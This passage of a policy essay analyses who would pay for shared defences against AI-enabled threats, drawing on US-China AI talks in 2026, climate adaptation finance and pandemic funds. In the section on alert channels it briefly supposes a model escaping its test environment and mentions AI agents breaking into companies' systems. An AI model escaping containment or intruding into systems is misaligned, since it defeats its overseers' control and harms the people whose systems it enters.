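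Distrust contributed to the end of Nunn-Lugar in Russia. In 2012, Russia said it would not renew the agreement on the old terms, and in late 2014, after annexing Crimea, it ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security. Russia and the United States both still had reason to keep bomb material from terrorists. A model of the payer's motives does not explain the withdrawal, because Russia was the recipient. A state can refuse free protection if accepting it means showing a rival its secrets.

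### When sharing a defence shares a capability

AI makes this problem harder because the same tool can often be used for both defence and attack. If the United States gave China a model to help Chinese hospitals find and fix flaws in their software, Chinese intelligence could use it to find flaws in American hospitals' software.

Even a small effect of this kind can change the earlier result. Suppose each dollar of shared protection also gives the rival some ability to attack, which is worth $0.10 to the rival and costs the payer $0.10. The payer's profit falls from $0.20 to $0.10 and the rival's rises from $0.80 to $0.90, so the payer stops once *k* exceeds 0.11. If the attacks cost the payer $0.20, it has no profit left and stops even if it doesn't mind the rival's gain.

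The United States faced a version of this problem with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Such locks on Soviet and Chinese weapons would have made everyone safer. American officials let the Soviet Union learn about the locks in the 1960s, but in the 1990s they reportedly declined to give China similar technology, partly because its details might reveal how American warheads worked.

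One way around the problem is to share a model's results but not the model. The United States can publish a fix for Windows without revealing how its model found the flaw. Attackers can still study the fix, as they do now, but China gains no new ability to search American systems. This works for software that both countries use, but not for the control program of a single Chinese waterworks, where somebody with a capable model has to examine the code itself. Sharing respirators, generators or outbreak warnings hardly raises the problem.

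American officials sometimes describe their country's lead in AI as its protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, any help that narrows the lead makes Americans less safe, so only measures that don't narrow it are worth sharing.

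### Terrorists as a common enemy

Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so the two should find it easiest to cooperate on protection against them. Kyle Chan makes three proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The two countries could agree on minimum safeguards for their models, which would stop attackers from choosing the laxer country's AI. They could exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models. They could also set up an emergency channel, for instance to establish who was responsible if a criminal group disguised its attack as the other government's.

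Chan's essay comes from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Three participants responded to it. Qi Haotian would begin with small, practical steps on specific dangers, because repeated contact builds trust that a grand agreement cannot create at the start. Qi also wants the United States and China to help poorer countries defend themselves, without imposing restrictions that hold back their development. Zheng Lefeng argues that an agreement between two states is too narrow, because attackers can use the least regulated AI anywhere. Zheng would take the matter to the United Nations.

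Michael O'Hanlon is more doubtful. Laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than missile silos, and states have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks such efforts will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. He suggests that China and Taiwan reach a settlement within the lifetimes of most of his readers, but hospitals could hardly wait that long for protection.

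Chan's proposals are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Exchanging names and sharing guidelines requires some officials and secure telephones. But the proposals do not address who would pay. Qi's technical assistance would need a budget, and Qi does not propose an amount or a way to divide the cost.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Official talks have moved in the direction Chan proposed. Zheng recalls that the first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

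In September 2026 Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American side kept chip controls out of the talks, though Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A few days later the two governments agreed to create the alert channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

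Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent was still warning against illusions about their differences.

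According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting produced an agreement that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that President Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. On the same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

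These steps fit the theory well. An alert costs almost nothing to send and spares both sides a dangerous misunderstanding, so even strong rivals should keep sending them. But because alerts cost so little, they are poor evidence that either state would spend real money on protection the other shares. Neither has announced a budget for the channel or the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

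A government that shares a useful alert may also give information to a rival. If it reports that a model escaped its test environment, for example, the rival learns what the model can do. Competing states therefore have the most reason to keep quiet about the incidents that are most worth reporting.

### Waiting for a crisis

Rivals may pay only after a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. They argue that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the deadlock because the United States has little reason to accept limits on its AI industry and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation.

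They do not expect every crisis to have this effect. The effect depends on whether leaders present the event as a shared danger, whether anyone has the accepted authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main states' interests stay aligned long enough for reforms to last.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions best. All the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at once, and officials understood how the damage spread. Central banks and finance ministries could act immediately. Governments then made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers and tightened the rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in these decisions, although the crisis hurt them too.

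Under the formula, a crisis might make a state more willing to pay. In the first example, the payer gained $1.20 per dollar and its rival $0.80. If a disaster convinces both that protection is worth two-thirds more than they had thought, those gains rise to $2.00 and about $1.33. The payer would then keep paying until *k* reached 0.75 instead of 0.25.

But a crisis can also raise *k*. Many AI disasters would have a foreign suspect, unlike the bank failures of 2008. If American investigators traced a wave of hospital attacks to a Chinese model, Congress would be more likely to punish China than to share the cost of defence with it. COVID-19 caused between 19 and 36 million excess deaths, by the estimate Wilkinson and colleagues cite. Governments still responded largely on their own, though they later created a fund for pandemics.

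The WannaCry attack of 2017 does not fit the argument well. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost England's health service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion. Britain reorganised its own response to cyberattacks, and the attack helped clarify that states should not attack hospitals. But Wilkinson and colleagues concede that it produced "minimal international governance", which they blame on the lack of any institution with authority or a prepared plan.

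Other shocks had equally little effect on shared protection. The CrowdStrike failure cost more than WannaCry but led to no common fund for repairs. In 2001, the American government rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and it did not reconsider when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States a few months later. Congress instead provided $5.6 billion over ten years, starting in 2004, for medicines to protect Americans from such attacks, as Barrett's theory predicts.

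Rivals have also cooperated without a crisis. No sudden disaster preceded the Soviet smallpox proposal. The US–China alert channel followed weeks in which prominent people called for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Break-ins by AI agents into real companies' systems that summer may have helped, but they were far from the catastrophe Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. Their argument is stronger for binding rules than for cheap practical measures.

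Their advice on preparation is useful even if they overstate the need for a crisis. They want governments to:

- draft treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable uses of AI;
- give national AI institutes the money and legal authority to respond to an emergency, with defined triggers and democratic oversight;
- develop technical means to shut down models and distribute patches quickly;
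- plan how to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic;
- maintain private diplomatic channels and contacts between experts;
- arrange for companies to share what they know with governments.

Most of this concerns rules and authority. Someone who wanted to use a crisis to raise money for hospitals would also prepare, in advance, a list of eligible purchases and a formula for dividing the bill. Otherwise governments would spend the months after the disaster arguing about shares, and might lose interest before they agreed.

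### Measuring the rivalry

A state's choice between two projects is better evidence of how strong the rivalry is than a refusal to pay. A state may refuse simply because it expects others to pay or doesn't know what it would gain. Suppose the American government could spend a dollar on a project that returns $1.20 to the United States and $0.80 to China, or on one that returns $1.05 to the United States and nothing to China. If it knowingly chooses the second, it gives up $0.15 to deny China $0.80. Its *k*, the amount it would give up to deny its rival a dollar, is therefore at least about 0.19.

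Governments face similar choices. An agency that finds a flaw in software used mainly in China can report it, keep it secret for its own use, or ignore it. A health ministry can place new outbreak laboratories where they would give its own citizens the earliest warning, or where they would give a rival's citizens less warning. Researchers rarely learn the reasons for such choices soon after they are made, but a few years of budgets and disclosed flaws would show a pattern.

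Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could give the alert channel a staff and a procedure, which would at least make it usable. Jointly funding DNA screening or outbreak detection in third countries, even with only a few million dollars, would be much stronger evidence that rivals will pay for shared protection, because each government would be spending its own money on something that also protects the other. Neither measure would require them to share an AI model.

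## What climate adaptation finance shows

Climate adaptation is the closest precedent for an international promise to pay for AI resilience. The United States and China have yet to spend money on a shared defence against AI, but governments have argued for three decades about who should pay to withstand climate change. In the 1992 UN climate convention, rich countries agreed to help vulnerable developing countries pay for adaptation, which includes sea walls, flood warnings and drought-resistant crops.

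### What rich countries promised

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. "Mobilise" let them count private investment that their public money had attracted, as well as grants and loans. They missed the target in 2020 and 2021. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts the total at $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024.

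Most of this money was for cutting emissions.

| Purpose | Amount in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | $86.9 billion | 64% |
| Adaptation | $34.7 billion | 25% |
| Projects that do both | $15.1 billion | 11% |

Adaptation's share of climate finance doubled from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell as money for emissions cuts grew faster. Governments have made three more promises since then.

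| Conference | Promise | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | Double adaptation money from its 2019 level by 2025 | Final figures due in 2027 |
| Baku, 2024 | At least $300 billion a year for all climate purposes by 2035 | First official review due in 2028 |
| Belém, 2025 | Make efforts to at least triple adaptation money by 2035 | No agreed sum |

The OECD calculated that donors would have had to raise public adaptation money by $5.8 billion, or 18%, in 2025 alone to keep the Glasgow promise. The Belém promise is vaguer because it doesn't specify the baseline that governments should triple. Tripling the public money that reached developing countries in 2024 would mean about $85 billion a year, while tripling the $40 billion that donors were aiming for in 2025 would mean $120 billion.

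Governments left a proposed $120 billion target undecided at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The conference also failed to agree on its main political text, which the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, a bulletin from an advocacy group for developing countries, and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on adaptation money. Both accounts suggest that it is risky to negotiate money for protection together with limits on what causes the harm. A proposal for AI resilience could fail in the same way if negotiators tied it to rules on AI development.

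### How far the money goes

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the money developing countries receive for climate adaptation with what they need. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) summarises UNEP's latest estimate, which is that they will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public money, about a tenth of that amount. The flow had grown by $1 billion in a year. At that pace it would take about 90 years to reach $120 billion.

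Even if governments triple adaptation finance by 2035, UNEP expects it to cover only 20% to 29% of the need after inflation. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) also puts the need at $420 billion. This is probably the same estimate in 2035 prices, since $85 billion and $120 billion are 20% and 29% of $420 billion.

The comparison leaves out what developing countries spend from their own budgets, so the gap does not measure how much protection is missing. It also leaves out what private companies need to spend to protect themselves, which could double the total need.

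The poorest countries get little climate finance. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total, according to the OECD. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz 2026), an investigation for the campaign group ONE, covers eight countries where half of the world's extremely poor people live. Excluding India, these countries have 43% of the extremely poor but receive 11% of the climate finance that donors pay. If money for a weakest-link good followed the same pattern, it would do little for anyone's safety, because the countries that determine everyone's level of protection would get the least.

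Donors may soon give less. They usually announce their climate spending several years ahead, and nearly all of those pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that only five countries have made new ones, and the UK is the only major donor among them. Pledged public money has fallen from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion.

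Actual spending will probably fall less than that, since Germany, France and Japan may still make pledges or spend without pledging. The EU and its members provided €32.3 billion of public climate finance in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council publishes 2025 international climate finance figures* (2026). But the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and many European governments have cut their aid budgets.

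### Why adaptation gets less than emissions cuts

Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in India slows warming in Germany as much as in India, while a sea wall in Bangladesh protects only the people behind it. Suppose a dollar from Germany would produce $3 of benefits in either project, and Germany receives 5% of the benefits from lower emissions. Germany would get back 15 cents from the emissions cut and nothing from the sea wall. That would not persuade a selfish government to pay, but it gives a government that is willing to help a reason to prefer emissions cuts.

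In *Climate adaptation could need $1.2 trillion a year by 2050*, Johansson and two colleagues from the consultancy McKinsey (2026) put the return on adaptation at three to one and ask why something so profitable goes unfunded. Part of the answer is that most of the return goes to someone other than the donor.

Adaptation also earns little revenue, so private investors have little interest in it. A solar farm can repay a bank by selling electricity, but the owner of a sea wall can't easily charge the people behind it. Of the $30.5 billion in private money that rich countries mobilised in 2024, only $3 billion, or about 10%, was for adaptation, compared with about 31% of the public money. The difference suggests that revenue matters a great deal to investors. Low revenue can't fully explain adaptation's small share, though, because public funders also gave most of their money to emissions cuts.

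Finally, the success of adaptation is harder to measure than that of mitigation. Engineers can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a wind farm saves and add them to the savings from other projects. A flood defence succeeds by preventing damage, but years may pass before a flood tests it, and its benefits are hard to add to those of a drought-resistant crop. Governments adopted a set of adaptation indicators in Belém but were still approving further work on them in Antalya, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

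The 2015 Paris Agreement says climate finance should aim for a balance between adaptation and emissions cuts, but it sets no share for either and no penalty for failing to achieve that balance.

### One project, four totals

Governments have no agreed rules for counting climate finance, so donors can report very different amounts for the same project. Suppose a donor lends a country $50 million to rebuild a coastal road on a higher embankment. The donor could report the whole loan or only the share that concerns adaptation. *Methodology database on international public finance for climate change*, from the French development research foundation Ferdi, gives an example in which the adaptation share is 64%, which reduces a commitment of 50 to 32.

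The country also has to repay the loan. To find out how much of it is really a gift, economists calculate its **grant equivalent**:

grant equivalent = amount lent – present value of the repayments

Present value is what future payments are worth today. If the country pays 1% interest for 20 years and then returns the $32 million, those payments are worth about $16 million today at a discount rate of 5%. The gift is the difference between $32 million and that value, or about $16 million. At an interest rate of 5%, there would be no gift.

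| What the donor counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The whole loan | $50 million |
| The adaptation part | $32 million |
| The grant equivalent of the adaptation part | $16 million |
| Only money added to existing aid, if the donor cut a health programme by the same amount | $0 |

The OECD counts loans at face value, and loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*. Face value indicates how much a country can build now, but the grant equivalent is a better guide to who pays, since a country that repays a loan at market rates has paid for its own protection.

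Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) estimates that the $137 billion reported for 2024 was worth only $33 billion to $45 billion, including $15 billion to $18 billion for adaptation. Oxfam campaigns for grants, and its total depends partly on its own judgment because it marks down projects whose climate purpose it thinks donors exaggerated.

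The last row of the table concerns **additionality**, the requirement that money for a new purpose be added to existing aid, not relabelled from it. The 1992 convention calls for "new and additional" money, but governments never agreed on a baseline. A donor that moves $1 billion from clinics to flood defences can report $1 billion more climate finance while its total aid stays the same. Oxfam and CARE object in their *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* that donors keep diverting development aid this way. Shrinking aid budgets make the problem worse. By Rivera and colleagues' count, countries that have cut or plan to cut their aid budgets provided 64% of government-to-government climate finance in 2024.

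The "climate finance" label can also cover a wide range of projects. Rivera and colleagues found that one Indian high-speed railway accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power and small local grids recorded in developing countries. A railway may well reduce emissions, but a single loan that large can hide a shortage of money for everything else.

Donors also make most payments years after they promise the money. Rivera and colleagues matched promises to payments and could trace $60.4 billion paid in 2024, compared with $101.6 billion of public climate finance in the OECD's figures. They could not find $11.9 billion of the difference in donors' own project records. The other $29.2 billion is the amount by which new commitments exceeded payments that year. Donors should still pay about half of that excess. Some of the rest may have reached recipients without appearing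 in public data, because four development banks do not publish project payments.

### Three funds and how they raise money

Governments have created several pooled funds for climate projects, but these supply only a small part of the money for adaptation. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that they provided nearly $920 million for it in 2024, 86% more than the average for the previous five years, though UNEP thinks the increase may not last. The 2024 total was about 3% of all international public money for adaptation. Donors send far more through their own aid agencies, where they control the spending, and through development banks, which mostly lend.

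**The Green Climate Fund**, which governments agreed to create in 2010, is the largest of these funds. Donors pledge money about every four years. They pledged about $10 billion in each of the first two rounds and nearly $13 billion for 2024–2027, but in 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion in unpaid pledges. The fund aims to spend half its money on adaptation, measured in grant equivalents, so a loan to a solar farm counts for less than a grant of the same size for a flood defence. Reviewing a proposal used to take about two years, and the fund now aims for nine months. Once a project is approved, the fund pays in instalments over the project's life, often five years or more.

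**The Adaptation Fund** was first financed by a levy on carbon credits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, companies could earn credits by cutting emissions in developing countries, and the fund received 2% of those credits to sell. This gave it an automatic income until the price of credits collapsed in the early 2010s. Since then the fund has relied mainly on donations, and in recent years it has raised less than half of its $300 million annual target. A new carbon market under the Paris Agreement will give it 5% of the credits, but its income from them will again depend on their price. Governments agreed in Antalya to move the fund fully under the Paris Agreement, with a 17-member board on which developing countries hold a majority.

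An automatic levy is therefore only as reliable as the market it taxes. A levy on AI companies' revenue would have the same weakness.

**The loss-and-damage fund** pays for harm that adaptation did not prevent, which Bernardi and colleagues would call remedy. Governments agreed to create it in 2022, after developing countries had sought such help for about three decades. All contributions are voluntary, and by 2025 donors had pledged less than $800 million. The fund opened its first call for proposals in November 2025, with $250 million available and a limit of $20 million per request. Carbon Brief calculates that Nepal's claim for $20 million would cover 0.7% of the cost of its floods.

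A country hit by an AI-enabled attack on its power grid could not wait three years for a new fund to open. A fund for AI resilience would need staff, rules and cash before the first attack, or it would do little except reimburse governments long afterwards.

### Sea walls and software patches

Hardening a power grid is like building a sea wall: it mostly benefits people nearby, earns little revenue and helps only in a disaster. The record of adaptation finance suggests that foreign donors will pay for only a small part of what is needed, and that the country itself will pay for most of it.

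Patching and outbreak detection should attract more money from self-interested donors because they also protect people outside the recipient country. In this respect, they are more like emissions cuts than sea walls.

But emissions cuts had two advantages: they benefited the donor, and they often earned enough to repay a loan. Patching and outbreak detection also benefit the donor, but they depend on the salaries of technicians and laboratory workers and mostly produce no income. The climate figures don't separate the two advantages, so we can't use them to estimate how much money a project attracts if it protects the donor but cannot repay a loan. Funding for such projects would most likely fall between the levels for emissions cuts and adaptation, with outbreak detection attracting more than patching because voters in donor countries know what a pandemic is like.

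Measurement is less of an obstacle for these tasks. Auditors can count how many hospitals installed a patch within a week, or how many days a laboratory took to report a new virus. These figures don't prove that anyone avoided an attack or an outbreak, but they are easier to compare across countries than the benefits of a sea wall.

Speed is a more serious difference. Rich countries gave themselves 11 years to reach $100 billion and took 13. Seas rise slowly enough that a late sea wall can still be useful for decades, but AI is getting better at hacking so quickly that a funding delay of two or three years could make a defence plan obsolete.

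### Who caused the danger

Rivera and colleagues say the $100 billion promise is based on the idea that the countries most responsible for climate change should help those that suffer most from it. Scientists can estimate each country's past emissions, and the same gas does the same damage wherever it comes from.

AI companies' responsibility is harder to establish. Most of the harm has not happened yet, and a criminal, rather than the developer, usually causes it directly. Several companies may have made models that could have helped the criminal, who may have used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

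The list of countries responsible for paying would also differ. The 1992 climate convention did not include China among the countries obliged to pay, and China remains outside that group even though its emissions are now the largest in the world. Adaptation finance between developing countries is voluntary, but it grew from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Global Issues. If states based contributions to AI resilience on where the leading developers are, the United States and China would head the list from the start, while Germany and Japan, which pay much of the climate bill, would owe relatively little. The fairest list would therefore depend mainly on two rivals that are the least willing to fund each other's protection.

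Rich countries refused to accept a legal duty to pay even for climate change, where the case for their responsibility is stronger than for AI. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they also stated that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. Adaptation finance has remained a form of aid, which a new government can cut.

A risk-based charge on AI developers could affect their next model, so governments could justify it without agreeing on who caused past harm. Climate charges based on responsibility for past emissions lack this advantage, because no charge can change what a factory emitted in 1970.

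### What to expect from an AI resilience pledge

The climate record offers some encouragement. Rich countries passed the $100 billion target, though late and under generous counting rules, even though no court or treaty could have forced them to. Having a single target and a regular tally probably helped, because everyone could see the shortfall. AI resilience has neither, and without an estimate of need, governments could choose almost any target and declare success.

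Suppose governments promised in 2027 to provide $3 billion a year for AI resilience, and delivered it the way they delivered climate finance. They would first reach $3 billion in 2040. An outside researcher might trace about 59% of the reported public money, or $1.8 billion, to actual payments. By Oxfam's method, the $3 billion would be worth between $0.7 billion and $1 billion. These figures are rough illustrations and partly measure the same shortfall, so multiplying them together would count some of it twice.

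The accounting disputes over climate finance would take new forms in AI resilience funding. Governments could relabel existing cybersecurity aid as AI resilience. Companies could count donated credits for their own models at list price, which overstates the gift much as counting a loan at face value overstates the aid. Development banks would find it easier to lend for data centres, which earn revenue, than to pay for technicians in rural hospitals.

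Governments could prevent some of these problems in the founding agreement. They could count only money that has reached recipients, value company credit at what it costs the company, and compare each year's spending with aid budgets from before the pledge. If the fund also paid for AI capacity, they could use grant equivalents to measure the share reserved for protection, as the Green Climate Fund does for adaptation. They could stagger the pledges so that only a few expire each year, unlike the climate pledges.

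## What pandemic preparedness finance shows

Pandemic preparedness protects donor countries as well as recipients, whereas climate adaptation mostly protects people far from the donor. When governments began planning in 2021 how to pay for preparedness, COVID-19 was killing people in rich and poor countries. If states will pay for shared protection out of self-interest, they should have done so then.

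*Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2021), a paper for the Independent Panel, which the World Health Organization (WHO) set up to investigate COVID-19, found that the world had no financial system for coordinating investment in the public goods that contain outbreaks.

### How the G20 panel reached $15 billion a year

In January 2021 the G20 asked a group of economists and health experts, the High Level Independent Panel, how to pay for protection against the next pandemic. The panel's report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), published that June, called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international money, on top of what countries should spend at home.

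The panel started from two studies, by the WHO and McKinsey, that listed the tasks preparedness requires, such as running laboratories and keeping vaccine factories ready, and estimated the cost of each. The panel subtracted what it expected private companies to pay, including 30% of the cost of manufacturing capacity. It then divided the cost of each country's own measures between the national budget and international money. International money would cover 88% of that cost in low-income countries, 24% in middle-income countries and nothing in rich ones. It would also cover the full cost of global capacities, such as vaccine supply.

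The result, in billions of dollars over five years, was as follows. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Purpose | Total | International money | National budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks | 74 | 26 | 49 |
| Strengthening health systems | 63 | 19 | 44 |
| Supplying vaccines, tests and treatments | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| All | 171 | 78 | 93 |

The international total comes to a little over $15 billion a year, but this is a very rough estimate. Using only the WHO's figures would have given $58 billion over the five years, and using only McKinsey's would have given $87 billion. The panel also left out the cost of fighting drug-resistant infections, about $9 billion a year, and most general improvements to weak health systems. Economists who advised the panel wanted $60 billion upfront for vaccine production alone, and expected this to bring $1.6 trillion in benefits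 if a pandemic came.

Someone could produce the missing estimate for AI resilience in the same way, by pricing each task for each group of countries and deciding how much outsiders should pay. The estimate would not show that any country was ready, though. In 2019 a well-known index ranked the United States first in the world for health security, and the panel conceded that such benchmarks poorly predicted how countries coped with COVID-19.

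### What the Pandemic Fund has raised

The panel wanted $10 billion of the yearly $15 billion to go into a new fund, and the rest to the WHO and other existing bodies. States would agree their contributions to the fund in advance, because the panel thought voluntary funding invites free riding. The G20 backed a fund but kept contributions voluntary. The Pandemic Fund opened at the World Bank in November 2022.

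At $10 billion a year, the Pandemic Fund would have received about $36 billion by June 2026. Instead it had pledges of nearly $3 billion from 28 contributors, by its own count (Pandemic Fund, 2026). That was no more than it had a year earlier, since the G20 High Level Independent Panel's follow-up report, *Closing the Deal* (2025), put pledges at about $3 billion in July 2025. Donors had signed contribution agreements for only a little over $2 billion of that. About a third of the money depended on the United States, which was cutting its spending on global health.

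The fund's most recent large fundraising campaign began in 2024 and aimed for at least $2 billion in new pledges. By the end of October that year, donors had promised $982 million, according to the World Bank (2024). The campaign continued into 2025, but the later totals suggest that little more came in.

Countries asked for far more money than the Pandemic Fund could give. KFF's *The New Pandemic Fund*, an analysis by an American health-policy organisation, reports that the first call for proposals offered $300 million and drew requests for over $7 billion. Over the first two rounds, 140 countries asked for about eight times the money available.

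The fund has awarded $1.4 billion in three rounds of grants to projects in 128 countries. It reports that these grants attracted another $6.1 billion from international partners and $4 billion from the countries themselves, or more than seven dollars for each dollar granted. Development banks and health ministries would probably have spent some of that money anyway. Even if all of it was new, the grants and international co-financing came to only about $2 billion a year. Preparedness money also flows through other channels, but the panel judged in 2025 that the total was still far short of $15 billion.

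Payments were also slow. By June 2024, 19 months after its launch, the fund had approved $365 million in total and transferred $86 million for projects (Pandemic Fund, 2024). Its board has since decided to accept applications on a rolling basis.

The fund has done better at choosing recipients. Nearly half of its grants have gone to sub-Saharan Africa, where the gaps are largest, whereas little climate finance reaches the poorest countries. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), a statement from its board, reports that the first two rounds helped train more than 140,000 health workers and improve over 12,000 facilities. In the same rounds, 71% of projects reported that they had become better at detecting and reporting disease quickly. These self-assessments are weak evidence of results, but the regional split suggests that a pooled fund will direct money to weak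 links if it has enough funding.

### How COVAX fell behind

Laboratories and training are easy to share in quiet times. COVAX had to share vaccines during an emergency. The WHO, Gavi and CEPI set it up in 2020 to give every country access to COVID-19 vaccines, and it was meant to work like this:

1. Rich countries would pay in advance for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies.
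2. COVAX would use the combined money to place orders with several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines worked.
3. As doses became available, countries would receive them in proportion to population until each could vaccinate 20% of its people.
4. After that, doses would go where the need was greatest.

Rich countries had a selfish reason to join COVAX. A state that had ordered only one vaccine could get a different one through COVAX if the first failed. But a rich state could also insure itself by ordering directly from several manufacturers, and most rich states did. Campaigners estimated that by December 2020, countries with 14% of the world's population had bought more than half of the expected supply of the leading vaccines. By then COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer economies, while the United States had committed over $10 billion to its own programme.

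These early orders brought some benefit to everyone. They paid for trials and factories when the vaccines might still have failed, and the whole world could use the knowledge of which ones worked. The doses were harder to share because there were too few of them in 2021. Suppose factories can make 100 million doses a month and rich countries have ordered the first 600 million. A later buyer that pays the same price still waits six months, and it can shorten the wait only by funding more factories.

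COVAX was that later buyer, and it also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November.

| Date | Doses COVAX had planned to deliver | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 | At least 170 million | About 65 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | About 900 million |
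| End of 2023, when it closed | – | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX delivered roughly what it had planned for 2021, but two years late. Some doses were also of little use. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

Governments would have hoarded vaccines even without rivalry between states. A government that cared nothing about its competitors' gains (*k* = 0 in the earlier formula) would still have vaccinated its own voters first. India, for example, had no wish to weaken the African countries that were waiting for its doses.

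Rivalry did affect one decision, the Trump administration's refusal to join COVAX in September 2020. A White House spokesman said the country would not be constrained by organisations under the influence of the WHO and China. Congress approved $4 billion for Gavi that December, and the United States joined COVAX under President Biden in January 2021. By then manufacturers had promised most of their early doses to other buyers.

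### Agreeing on shares before the next shortage

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to stop this from happening again. No country voted against it, though 11 abstained. Its central bargain is between countries where a new disease may appear and countries with drug companies. The first group would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

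Without a bargain like this, countries may stop sharing samples. Indonesia withheld its bird flu samples in 2007 because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not expect to afford.

States cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex that settles the details. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After another two weeks of talks in November, they are aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

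The disagreements are basic. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a week of talks in September ended calmly but without consensus on which pathogens the annex should cover and what a country must do when it finds one. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of those talks raised the issue of contracts, because they want the companies' promises to be enforceable. A few days earlier, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

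Contracts that commit companies to hand over 20% of their output would help, but governments could still block the exports. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia that the manufacturer was ready to send.

More factories in more places would make such bans less harmful. In *Closing the Deal*, the G20 High Level Independent Panel recommends at least one centre for making protective equipment in each region, with a stockpile of reusable respirators and the ability to switch to emergency production within 14 days. For tests for an unknown disease, the panel suggests paying manufacturers to keep capacity idle. States have the least incentive to fund this standby capacity, but it is the only one of these remedies that reduces the shortage rather than just changing who suffers from it.

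### The United States leaves the WHO

The Pandemic Agreement will not bind the United States, which stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

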